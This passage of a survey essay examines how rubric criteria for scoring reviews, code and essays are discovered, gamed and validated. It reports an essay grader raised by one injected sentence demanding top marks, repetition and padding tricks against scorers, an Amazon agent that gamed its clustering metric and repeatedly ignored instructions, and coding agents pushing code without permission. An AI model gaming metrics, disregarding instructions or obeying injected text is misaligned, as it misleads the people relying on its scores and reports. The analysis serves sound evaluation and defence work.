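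Their theoretical argument concerns the direction in which each update moves the policy. Let $g_U$ be the update under a complete rubric and $g_R$ the update under the actual one. If the true reward is a weighted sum, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_{\text{missing}}\rVert_1$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for an answer and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria tightens the limit on how far training can go astray, but the formula doesn't help anyone find them.

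Rezaei and colleagues started from human-written rubrics. Training on the fixed rubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs, from 30.0% to 46.4%. With added criteria, the win rate reached 55.0% when the comparison answers came from the previous version of the policy and 54.0% when they came from the original model.

Much of this improvement disappears once the benchmark adjusts for length. The adjusted win rate was 28.2% before training, 28.0% after training with fixed rubrics, and 30.4% and 31.5% after training with the two kinds of added criteria. Training with the same general requirements for every prompt did about as well as adding criteria, at 30.3%.

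The model that proposes new criteria has no reader votes to learn from, because no reader has seen the policy's answers yet. On a review site, the new criteria would reflect a language model's idea of a good review until readers had rated some of the policy's reviews.

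## Evidence from systems in use

Meituan is one of the few companies that have published what happened when they put a searched rubric into a working product. Coding assistants, book recommendations and exam scoring provide related evidence. Exam scoring is the best evidence of how writers respond, because people have been trying to get high marks from machines for decades.

### Meituan's live trial

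Meituan wanted better reviews to appear higher on its merchants' pages. Lan and colleagues ran AutoQual with a target score built from click-through rates and got five criteria: informativeness, actionable advice, colloquial expression, real examples, and credible and engaging language. The team added two more by hand, that a review is not promotional copy and that it is not AI-generated, and put all seven into the existing ranking model. In a live A/B test from 18 January to 7 February 2025, average time spent browsing reviews rose by 1.42%, the number of reviews viewed per user by 0.79%, and the conversion rate of users who viewed reviews by 0.27%.

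The test can't show how much of the gain came from the search. Users may dislike adverts and machine-written text more than anything else on a review page, so a filter for those two things alone might have produced most of it. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed four groups of users: one with the old ranking, one with the five searched criteria, one with the two manual ones, and one with all seven. The team also had to add the rule about promotional copy by hand. People write promotional copy to attract clicks, so a search for criteria that predict clicks is unlikely to produce one that penalises it.

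Lan and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If the 0.27% is a relative change and one review reader in ten buys something, the change amounts to 27 extra purchases per 100,000 readers. By the usual standards, a trial would need about 20 million readers in each group to detect that reliably. Meituan is large enough to run such a trial, but the paper doesn't show that this one was big enough. The conversion rate also covers only people who viewed reviews, and a new ranking can change who views them.

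The trial is also fairly loosely connected to AutoQual's other results. Meituan's software could only accept general criteria that suit every kind of business, so the trial didn't test the domain-specific ones. The paper's searches also used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a language model released in September 2025, so the five criteria in the trial must have come from an earlier version of the system.

In one respect, the trial is stronger evidence than a holdout test. If a criterion predicted clicks only because the reviews that met it had been in better positions on the page, moving such reviews up would not make people open more reviews overall. The trial is therefore some evidence that the seven criteria together cause engagement rather than just correlate with it.

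Engagement is very close to the click-through rate the search was already predicting, since one of the outcomes was how many reviews people open. Colloquial, engaging language could raise both without telling diners anything useful. Longer browsing is ambiguous, since people may be enjoying the reviews or struggling to find what they need. Conversion is a little less closely tied to clicks, but a persuasive review can also lead people to buy a bad meal.

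Refund requests, complaints, customers' ratings after their visit, and whether they come back would be better tests of quality, as would product returns for a shop that sells goods. These outcomes are rarer than clicks and take longer to appear, but a large platform could measure them. If 2% of purchases lead to a complaint, detecting a fall to 1.9% takes about 300,000 purchases per group.

### The same criteria against different outcomes

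*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. The study covers 38,241 conversations between users and the coding agent OpenHands. Language models proposed criteria to distinguish successful from unsuccessful work, and experts edited them into a list of 24, including "repeated the same failed action at least three times". Without seeing how the work turned out, a judge then applied the list to each piece of work, from the user's request to the agent's report that it had finished.

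The researchers compared these criteria with three kinds of outcome. On two benchmarks, SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, the outcome was whether the code passed its tests. In real use, the outcomes were whether the project accepted the proposed change (a *merge*) and whether the agent's code survived, meaning that at least half of its lines remained in the final merged version.

The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the success rate was when a criterion was present. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant. The paper doesn't identify the real-world outcome used in its detailed table, but one figure matches a result that the text appears to attribute to code survival.

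| Criterion | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | (+1) |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | (−1) |
| Misunderstood the user's intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Mismanaged files | (−2) | (−3) | +6 |
| Added features nobody requested | (−2) | −5 | +4 |

A search that used benchmark results would keep "repeated a failed action" as a strong sign of bad work, but one that used surviving code would give it a small positive weight. Repetition is unlikely to make code better, so something else probably explains the positive weight. For example, agents may get stuck more often on large jobs, and users may be more inclined to keep the results of those jobs.

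The way the researchers measured survival may explain some of the other differences. Work gets a survival score only if they can trace a saved change to it. Attempts so incomplete that the agent never saved anything are therefore missing from the data, which would hide much of the harm from incomplete work. Work by agents that took risky actions without permission also had a survival rate 5 points higher. One listed example is pushing code straight into the project's main branch, which could help code survive regardless of its quality.

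Merges are also an imperfect measure, because several conversations can contribute to one change and users may fix or undo the agent's work before the project accepts it. Requests to undo work, which seem a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction, were associated with a survival rate 13 points lower but were less strongly linked to merges.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained *critics*, small models that predict success from a record of the agent's work. They measured accuracy by how often a critic scored successful work above unsuccessful work, so guessing gives 0.50. Critics trained only on benchmark data scored 0.48 on merges and 0.45 on survival. The researchers conclude that passing tests is a poor guide to real outcomes. But such a critic also did worse than random choice at picking the best of eight attempts at SWE-bench tasks (45.6% against 57.9%), so the low scores may partly reflect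 a bad critic.

With real-world data added to the training, a critic that predicted only the outcome scored 0.64 on merges and 0.65 on survival. Training it to predict the 24 criteria as well raised the survival score to 0.69 but lowered the merge score to 0.58. The 0.69 applies when work counts as successful only if all of its code survived. When half was enough, accuracy fell to 0.54. Teams that each tried only one of these definitions of success could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the criteria help.

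### An agent that never questioned its metric

In the coding study, people chose the outcomes and could compare them, but an agent given a single metric may never consider an alternative. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of using such agents to improve the models behind Amazon's book recommendations.

One of the two systems sorted millions of books into clusters, with smaller clusters inside larger ones. Its main metric was *weighted coherence*, which measures how similar the books in a cluster are:

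$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

Here $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the average similarities at the top three levels. The agent found that allowing more clusters raises this score almost automatically, because the books in smaller clusters are more similar to each other. At the deeper levels, many clusters shrank to a single book, which made them perfectly coherent but useless for browsing.

In response, the team restricted the number of levels and added a measure of whether clusters were usable. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent still never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size all at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflict. The agent kept optimising without raising that possibility, and a person had to design a solution outside the model.

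The team reported several metrics to the agent, explained in its instructions why each one mattered to customers, and had people check the results between runs. These practices helped only in part. The agent took some account of the extra metrics, but it still had one number to maximise. It also didn't always follow its written instructions. They told it not to retest a training length that had already failed, but it did this at least six times. The paper doesn't compare runs with and without each practice, so the claim that they helped rests on the team's judgement.

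The agent couldn't edit the scoring program. This is a sensible precaution, but it means somebody else has to notice when the metric is wrong. AutoQual's agent has the same limit. It can propose any criterion, but it can't reject clicks as a poor measure of a good review.

Amazon's second system is a more hopeful example. During an unrelated experiment, its agent found that about 83% of the books had no entry in the recommendation index, and it designed a way to include them using their text. Nobody had asked for this, and the metric didn't reward it. Chandran and colleagues think the agent noticed the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. An agent searching for a rubric might similarly be more likely to question a criterion like review length if it were given each review's age and number of views, though nobody seems to have tested this.

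### People who write for a scoring machine

Essay-scoring researchers had words for proxies before Goodhart's law existed. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) traces them to Ellis Page, who in 1966 called the quality of real interest a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox". For example, the share of uncommon words is a prox for good diction. E-rater, a program from the testing company ETS, applied this principle by measuring features such as length, grammar and vocabulary and weighting them by a regression on human marks. A searched rubric differs mainly in that an agent chooses the features.

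ETS tested early on whether people could fool e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts and others to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. They told the writers how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for. The 27 writers submitted 63 essays. E-rater scored higher than the human readers' average on 26 of the 30 essays meant to be overrated, but lower than that average on only 10 of the 24 meant to be underrated. The study is summarized in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014).

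E-rater may have scored this batch too high overall, which would make some of the 26 successes less impressive. But in 20 of them, the score was at least one point too high on a six-point scale. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times.

E-rater's scores on these essays correlated at 0.42 and 0.37 with those of the two human readers, whose scores correlated at 0.82 with each other. A later study in the same collection found that, on ordinary essays, e-rater agreed with a human reader about as well as a second human did. The program had changed between the studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, high agreement on ordinary essays is weak evidence of agreement on essays by people who know the rubric.

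ETS then added a check that sends repetitive essays to human readers. For the GRE, a graduate admissions test, it also decided not to count e-rater's score. As Wendler and Bridgeman describe the system, a human score stands unless e-rater's differs too much. In that case a second person reads the essay, so fooling e-rater could lead only to another human reading.

In 2014, Perelman and three students built a program called BABEL, which generates essays of grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words. They submitted the essays to a paid practice site that used e-rater to score them. Of 38 essays, 16 got the top score of 6, including one with the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

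ETS researchers responded with a detector for BABEL essays, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They call such defences an iterative process, in which each new gaming strategy needs evaluating as it is discovered. Perelman objects that students can't run BABEL in an exam but can memorise rare words and pad their essays, which the detector would probably miss. His objection seems right, because filtering out one kind of bad text doesn't stop the rubric from rewarding the features that made it score well.

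There is less evidence about real test takers. E-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did, a gap that didn't appear for Taiwan. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which human raters mark down as partly off topic. They also found that e-rater gave too much credit for length and was too lenient on some language errors, so coaching may explain only part of the gap.

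### Essay scorers built on language models

Newer scorers have some of the same weaknesses. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) trained a small language model on about 15,500 school essays with human marks. The model agreed closely with human marks on other essays. Repeating an essay's text twice in the same submission raised the score by an average of 0.93 points out of 6, and including it three times raised the score by 1.28. Adding impressive words or a paragraph of pompous nonsense slightly lowered the score, so BABEL's approach might not work on this model.

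A scorer much closer to a searched rubric handled repetition better. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system in which language models judge specific features of an answer and a regression combines their judgments. The answers describe how a student would handle a situation at work or in class. Duplicating an answer lowered its average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5. Restating the question made answers 77% longer but barely changed the score. One plausible reason is that a second copy gives the judge no new behaviour to credit, but the two studies also used different models and very different texts.

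Adding a stock sentence about approaching the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" worked a little better, raising the average score to 3.28. The spread of scores also narrowed, which suggests that weaker answers gained the most.

Walsh and Ivan also paired answers with the wrong questions. When the new question tested a different skill, the average fell to 1.69, but when it tested the same skill, it fell only to 2.38. They describe this as an appropriate penalty. A less comfortable reading is that an answer about the wrong situation kept about two thirds of its points above the minimum. Students could prepare one good answer about teamwork and use it for every teamwork question. (Both authors work for the company that runs the test.)

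Other results depend on what the scorer compares an answer with. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model graders a reference answer and found that verbosity and guesswork didn't raise scores and often lowered them. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), an automated grader was almost perfect on real answers, but before retraining on examples of gaming it accepted 6% to 44% of fake ones, depending on the strategy. Listing many plausible answers fooled it most often.

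Unlike e-rater, language models can also follow instructions hidden in the essays they grade. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested a grader with no protection against this. Adding one sentence that demanded the maximum score raised marks by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. A review site that uses a judge would need to guard against such instructions from the first day, since a seller can try them without knowing any of the criteria.

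### The limits of field evidence

Researchers can plant a bias in an experiment and see whether a search picks it up, but they can't do this with existing reviews or code because nobody knows their true quality. Field studies can show that two proxies for quality disagree, as code survival and test results do, but not how far either is from true quality. BABEL's essays are a rare exception, since everyone agrees that they deserve low marks. They prove that a scorer can fail badly, but they don't show how often it fails on real essays.

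Companies also tend to change several things at once. In Amazon's index system, the best result was 1.10 times the hand-tuned baseline with one agent, 1.45 times after the team added an agent to fix code, and 1.82 times after it added another to suggest new directions. But each stage built on the experiments before it, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the gains came from the extra experiments rather than the extra agents.

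The 1.82 is also a best case, because it comes from a success rate of 6.90% on one day's purchases. The average over 11 days was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline. The search had recorded the same 6.90% for this version of the model, so the agent had probably been optimising for that best day. Critics of a system can also be selective. Perelman's web page, *BABEL Generator*, mentions an essay that e-rater rejected with a score of 0, but the published count of 38 seems to leave it out.

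Unpublished trials are harder to correct for. If a company tests 40 useless changes to its ranking, about one will show a statistically significant improvement by luck. Meituan's paper reports one trial and doesn't say whether there were others. Companies have little reason to write up a new ranking that made no difference, so the published gains are probably larger than a typical site would get.

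## Checking a criterion before it is kept

Suppose a site's staff have 2,000 clothing reviews with helpful votes, as AutoQual did, and want to know which discovered criteria to trust. The table lists ten checks in order, starting with those that take the least work, so that only criteria that pass them need new ratings. The checks come from several fields, and none of the studies described here tested all ten together.

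| Step | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate labels for proposing, selecting and final testing | Criteria that only fit the reviews they came from | Confounding | Fewer labels for each job |
| 2. A fixed list of candidates | Attempts that nobody counted | Bad candidates already on the list | Later ideas must wait for new labels |
| 3. Correction for multiple testing | Most chance correlations | Confounding | Loses weak but real criteria |
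| 4. Decoy criteria | Luck that the selection method itself adds | Confounding | Computing time |
| 5. Repeated selection on resampled data | Choices that depend on a few reviews | Luck that runs through the whole sample | Computing time |
| 6. Adjustment for length and exposure | Confounders on record | Unrecorded or badly measured confounders | Records of views and dates |
| 7. A second target score | Quirks of the first score | Faults that both scores share | A few hundred new ratings |
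| 8. Counterfactual pairs | Features that accompany quality without adding to it | Claims that readers can't check | Rewrites and readers |
| 9. Human review | Unclear or plainly undesirable criteria | Confounded criteria that sound sensible | Experts' time |
| 10. A short trial of optimising | Easy ways to game the rubric | Tricks that take long training to find | Model runs and readers |

### Three sets of labels and a closed list

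The site could use 600 reviews to propose criteria, 1,000 to select them, and 400 for a single test at the end. It should split the reviews by product, so that reviews of the same coat don't end up in two sets. Selecting with fewer labels is noisier. The correlation of a useless criterion has a standard deviation of 0.032 with 1,000 labels, compared with 0.022 with all 2,000.

A site with only 80 ratings has too few to split this way. It would probably do better to use all 80 to weight a short list of criteria taken from expert advice, and collect new ratings for the final test.

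The agent should finish its list of, say, 200 candidates before it gets any feedback from the selection labels. Every alternative wording or measuring tool that the site will compare on those labels counts as a candidate. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026), which uses language models to generate hypotheses about job advertisements, shows how much bookkeeping this can take. One of its sets contains 1,867 tests, of which 1,271 recheck earlier definitions. The study doesn't count results from reused advertisements as independent replications. It also corrects for multiple testing within each set separately, so the chance of an error somewhere in the study is higher than in any one set.

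If the agent finds a good criterion after the list closes, it can't be checked until new labels are available. One-bit feedback is a less strict alternative.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg rule on 200 candidates

A *p-value* is the probability that a useless criterion would show a link with votes at least as strong as the one observed. If all 200 candidates were useless, about 10 would still have a p-value below 0.05. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) reports that the chance of at least one such false positive is over 64% for 20 independent tests and over 99% for 100.

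The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.00025. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule is more lenient because it controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of useless criteria among those kept:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the number of criteria kept and $V$ is how many of them are useless. The site first picks a rate it can tolerate, $q$, and sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the last rank $i$ at which

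$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and keeps that criterion and every one ranked above it. With 200 candidates and $q = 0.1$, the limit is 0.0005 for the first criterion and rises by 0.0005 with each rank. In this invented example, 18 candidates have p-values below 0.05, and the top eight are:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0015 |
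| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0028 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |
| 7 | 0.0061 | 0.0035 |
| 8 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 |

If all the later p-values are also above their limits, the site keeps six criteria. The fifth stays, although its p-value is above its limit, because the sixth meets its limit. Bonferroni would keep only the first. If all 200 candidates were useless, the rule would keep one or more of them at most 10% of the time.

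With 1,000 labels, the sixth criterion's p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09, so the correction does little harm. With 80 labels, a criterion that has to pass at the first rank needs a correlation of about 0.38. A criterion with a true correlation of 0.30 would reach that threshold only about one time in five. Cutting the list to 20 candidates lowers the threshold to about 0.31, so it helps to keep the list short when labels are scarce.

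The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that holds under any dependence makes the limits for 200 tests about 5.9 times stricter. Neither version protects against confounding.

The rule also requires the complete list of p-values, which an agent that keeps proposing criteria never has. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* therefore uses *online* control, which tests each hypothesis as it arrives. This method still requires labels that the agent did not use to write the new criteria.

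### Testing thousands of text features at once

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) develops a method for much longer lists. In its example, 100 of 10,000 features have a real effect. Uncorrected tests at the 5% level would pick about 595 features, and 83% of them would be false positives.

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on other text, so the list of features can't depend on the labels. The autoencoder converts each text into several thousand yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discusses politics. For each feature $j$, the researcher calculates a statistic from values $X_{ij}$, one for each text $i$.

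The next step is to find out how large these statistics become by luck. The method draws a random weight $\xi_i$ for each text from a standard normal distribution and calculates

$$S_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\,(X_{ij} - \bar{X}_j)$$

for every feature, then records the $k$-th largest result. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these records becomes the threshold for a discovery. All the features of a text share one weight, so the simulated luck has the same correlations between features as the real data. In large samples, the chance of $k$ or more false discoveries is then at most 5%.

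Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which people described the causes of inflation in their own words, some having earlier read an expert's explanation. With 758 answers and 5,420 features, Carlson found 97 differences between the groups using Bonferroni, 106 using the new method with $k=1$, and 162 with $k=5$. In a second experiment with 673 answers, the new method yielded 3 differences with $k=1$ and 17 with $k=5$.

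Up to four of those 17 could easily be false, which may be acceptable in exploratory research. In a rubric with ten criteria, four useless ones would be a lot, so a site should use $k=1$ or perhaps 2.

A real difference can also be hard to put into words, and a rubric can only use a feature if a judge can recognise it from its description. A language model writes a description of each discovery, and another model uses the description to predict which held-out texts have the feature. In the second experiment, none of the three strict discoveries got a description that passed Carlson's accuracy standard. One of these discoveries was the word "a" or "an" before "result".

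### Decoys and knockoffs

Decoys show how well useless criteria do under the site's own selection method. The simplest test is to shuffle the votes among the reviews and run the selection again. Any criterion it then finds is a false positive. Carlson recommends a similar placebo test with made-up experimental groups.

Shuffling the votes works with any score, including AutoQual's mutual information, and needs no new judge calls because the criterion values don't change. A thousand shuffles show how well the best set of ten criteria would score by luck. To get p-values as low as the first Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.0005, the site needs at least 1,999 shuffles. If the agent proposed criteria after seeing the same votes, the site also has to repeat the proposal stage on the shuffled votes, which takes much more computation.

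*Knockoffs* are more elaborate decoys, one for each criterion. A program generates a fake column of values that has the same correlations with the other criteria as the real column does, without using the votes. More exactly, swapping any set of criteria with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The site then fits one model to the real and fake columns together and compares their importance:

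$$W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde{Z}_j|$$

Here $Z_j$ is the importance of criterion $j$, such as its regression weight, and $\tilde{Z}_j$ is that of its knockoff. For a useless criterion, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values is therefore an estimate of how many of the large positive values are due to luck. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of criteria with $W_j$ at or above $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number at or below $-t$. The site finds the smallest positive $t$ for which

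$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

and keeps the criteria that $N_+(t)$ counts.

For example, if 20 criteria are at or above 0.2 and one is at or below −0.2, the ratio is 2/20, which just passes at $q = 0.1$. If nine are at or above 0.2 and none are at or below −0.2, the ratio is 1/9, which fails. At $q = 0.1$, the method therefore keeps either no criteria or at least ten. A shorter rubric requires accepting a higher error rate, such as $q = 0.2$ for five criteria.

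*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the internal features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, 129 (about 25%) passed at $q = 0.1$. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

That conclusion is too strong, because a feature that tracks sentiment well can still be rejected if it duplicates another. Knockoff selection searches for the smallest set of variables that makes all the others unnecessary, as *Where to Intervene* (2025) explains. Enkhbayar's figures are consistent with most rejected features adding little. Of the 383 rejected, 203 had positive values and 180 did not, which is close to the even split expected by chance. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative values as misleading,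 but useless features are expected to produce some negative values, which the method uses to set its threshold.

The guarantee also depends on how realistic the knockoffs are. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although many of these features are zero for most sentences. A review criterion such as "mentions washing" would have the same problem. Near-duplicates such as word count and paragraph count also weaken the test, because each knockoff has to closely resemble its original.

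Knockoffs are random, so a different draw can give a different list. *Knoop* (2025) describes an existing remedy, which is to run the procedure several times and combine the results. The method can also return an empty list. When it does, the algorithm in *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) raises the permitted error rate in steps of 0.05 until at least one feature passes. A site shouldn't copy this, since an empty list may be the right answer.

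### Repeating the selection on parts of the data

A criterion may owe its place to a handful of unusual reviews. To check, the site can draw a random half of the selection reviews, choose ten criteria from that half, and repeat this 100 times. It then keeps the criteria that were chosen in, say, at least 80% of the halves. A standard bound for this method, *stability selection*, limits the expected number of useless criteria kept:

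$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{s^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,m}$$

where $s$ is the number chosen each time, $\pi$ is the required share of halves and $m$ is the number of candidates. For ten out of 200 and a share of 80%, this is about 0.8. The bound assumes that the useless candidates are interchangeable and that the selection does no worse than random choice.

Stability is weaker evidence than new data, because a useless criterion that happens to correlate at 0.31 with 80 ratings will also correlate positively with almost every half of them. Near-duplicates can make useful criteria fail the check. Word count and paragraph count, for example, might each be selected half the time, leaving both below the 80% threshold, so the site should group such criteria first.

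Some systems check criteria for consistency only with the data they came from. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) infers a person's preferences from their past writing and keeps a criterion only if a set share of those same texts, possibly all, meet it. A criterion that describes what the texts have in common will therefore pass whether or not it reflects a lasting preference. A later training stage helps by comparing another text by the same person with machine-written imitations.

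### What a criterion adds to length and exposure

To adjust for length, the site predicts both the criterion and the votes from length, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left. With one control $Z$ and linear predictions, this gives the *partial correlation*

$$r_{FY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{FY} - r_{FZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

Suppose a criterion correlates 0.30 with votes and 0.50 with length, and length correlates 0.60 with votes. The numerator of the partial correlation is $0.30 - 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0$, so the criterion predicts nothing beyond length. The same method works with several controls, and Carlson's tests can include them. The site should rerun its correction for multiple testing on the p-values from the tests with controls. It should also compare reviews of similar length, in case the effect of length is not linear.

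Exposure is harder to adjust for because it is partly a result of quality. A good review gets votes, moves up the page and is then viewed more, so adjusting for total views removes some of the effect of quality. The posting date avoids this problem because it is fixed before anyone votes, but it measures exposure only roughly.

Adjusting for a rough measure of a confounder leaves much of the confounding in place. In the earlier invented example, "mentions the product's original release" correlated 0.42 with votes only because of exposure. If a review's age correlates 0.8 with exposure, and is linked to the criterion and the votes only through exposure, adjusting for age lowers the 0.42 to about 0.21. With 1,000 labels, that is still highly statistically significant. Recording where each review appeared on the page, and for how long, would help more than refining the statistics.

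### A second score for the survivors

Other confounders may be missing from the site's records. The site can look for them indirectly with a second target score that has different faults. For example, it can assign reviews at random to paid readers and ask how much each review helped them choose.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) shows why a criterion should be checked before it is kept. Its agent looked for features that make one news headline more popular than another. One of its hypotheses is that words such as "secret" and "shocking" make a headline more popular. These words may well attract readers, but popularity doesn't measure whether those readers felt misled afterwards.

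Testing only the ten surviving criteria reduces the number of ratings needed. With about 330 ratings, the test for each criterion has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, even after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The clearest reason to remove a criterion is that it predicts the two scores in opposite directions. For example, repeated failed actions by coding agents predicted failure on benchmarks but slightly better survival of the code in real use. If a criterion merely fails to predict the second score, that score may be too noisy or may measure something else.

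The two scores can still share a fault. For example, paid readers and ordinary shoppers may both like confident writing, whether or not it is accurate. The next check uses counterfactual pairs, and it applies to criteria that the site plans to use as writing advice or as a reward.

### How well people spot a bad criterion

Lan and colleagues expect people to find and remove undesirable criteria because the list is readable. *AutoMetrics* recommends that domain experts remove spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses. Neither paper tests how well people do this, and the *AutoMetrics* team did no formal user study.

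Experiments on related tasks are discouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people were shown models that worked identically but differed in how much of their workings people could see. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing inside the model made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The task was to catch bad predictions, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people would judge a list of criteria.

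*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) includes a study in which 200 people rated whether a model that identifies dog breeds was fit for use, most of them with the help of explanations of its decisions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. The paper concludes that such explanations may be ineffective for detecting spurious signals that people don't already know about. If this also applies to rubrics, asking reviewers to "check the list" won't achieve much, and they need to know which spurious signals to look for, such as exposure, product popularity and star rating.

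In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers judged whether visualised features of image models showed the main object or something else, such as the background. They marked 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious. The paper warns that this approach may miss signals that don't show up in a picture, such as gender or race. Similarly, a criterion's wording doesn't show how exposed it is to Goodhart's law.

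A site can test how well its reviewers spot bad criteria. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a design in which data scientists examine models and are scored on how well they distinguish those known to use spurious correlations from those known not to. The site could similarly add a few sensible-sounding criteria that it knows are linked only to a review's age. The share of these that reviewers remove, and the number of good criteria they remove by mistake, would show how reliable their approval is.

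People seem more useful for deciding what to measure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, lets a person edit them, and picks the automatic check for each criterion that best matches the person's grades. The paper compares EvalGen with a fully automatic system on the product descriptions that *AutoMetrics* later used. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, but EvalGen caught 73% of the bad ones with four checks, while the automatic system caught 49% with nine. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the descriptions themselves, so EvalGen's results may be close to its best case.

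They also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen on a task of finding names in tweets. Five changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two people began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun and later wanted to accept answers in which most items were. One twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7.

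With this "criteria drift", the grades themselves keep changing. This is harmless, even helpful, while people are proposing criteria, and one participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. But if people rewrite a criterion after seeing the selection results, it becomes a new candidate. A site should therefore let its reviewers argue over the proposal reviews, regrade the early ones, and settle the wording before selection begins.

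Reviewers also need to see a criterion applied to real texts. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubricCraft* that nobody can validate a rubric just by reading it. They apply the rubric to several attempts at the same spreadsheet task and look for four faults: unfair criteria, missing criteria, criteria that give every attempt the same verdict, and criteria that a judge can't decide from the evidence. Edits made during a review need testing too. In an audit of 19 repairs, 11 made the rubric better, four made it worse and four made no difference. AI agents did the audit, so these figures need some caution.

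### Learning from comments

Unlike a vote, a comment such as "doesn't say whether it shrinks" gives a reason, which points directly to a criterion. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns criteria from comments that experts attach to particular passages. A language model drafts a rubric from the comments and uses it to predict what an expert would write about other passages. Each failed prediction is linked to the criteria that produced it, so the model can correct those criteria.

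A language model scored the match with the reference comments from 0 to 10. The average across nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 after refinement. The gains were much smaller on the only two tasks that used comments from real reviewing, where the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. For the other seven tasks, a language model had created the comments from existing criteria, so there was a clear rubric to recover.

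For a review site, comments would be a good source of candidate criteria. They don't depend on how many people saw a review, and they can reveal an important criterion that nobody would guess from votes. Experts may misjudge what shoppers need or give a respectable reason for a snap reaction, so their criteria should go through the same checks.

### A short trial of optimising

Before the site trains a model on the rubric, it can have a model write 16 versions of a review from each of 200 sets of customers' notes. Readers then compare the version that scores highest on the rubric with one chosen at random. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 16 is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, which is enough selection to expose easy tricks such as padding. If readers don't prefer the highest-scoring versions, the site can check which criteria gave those versions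 higher scores than the random ones.

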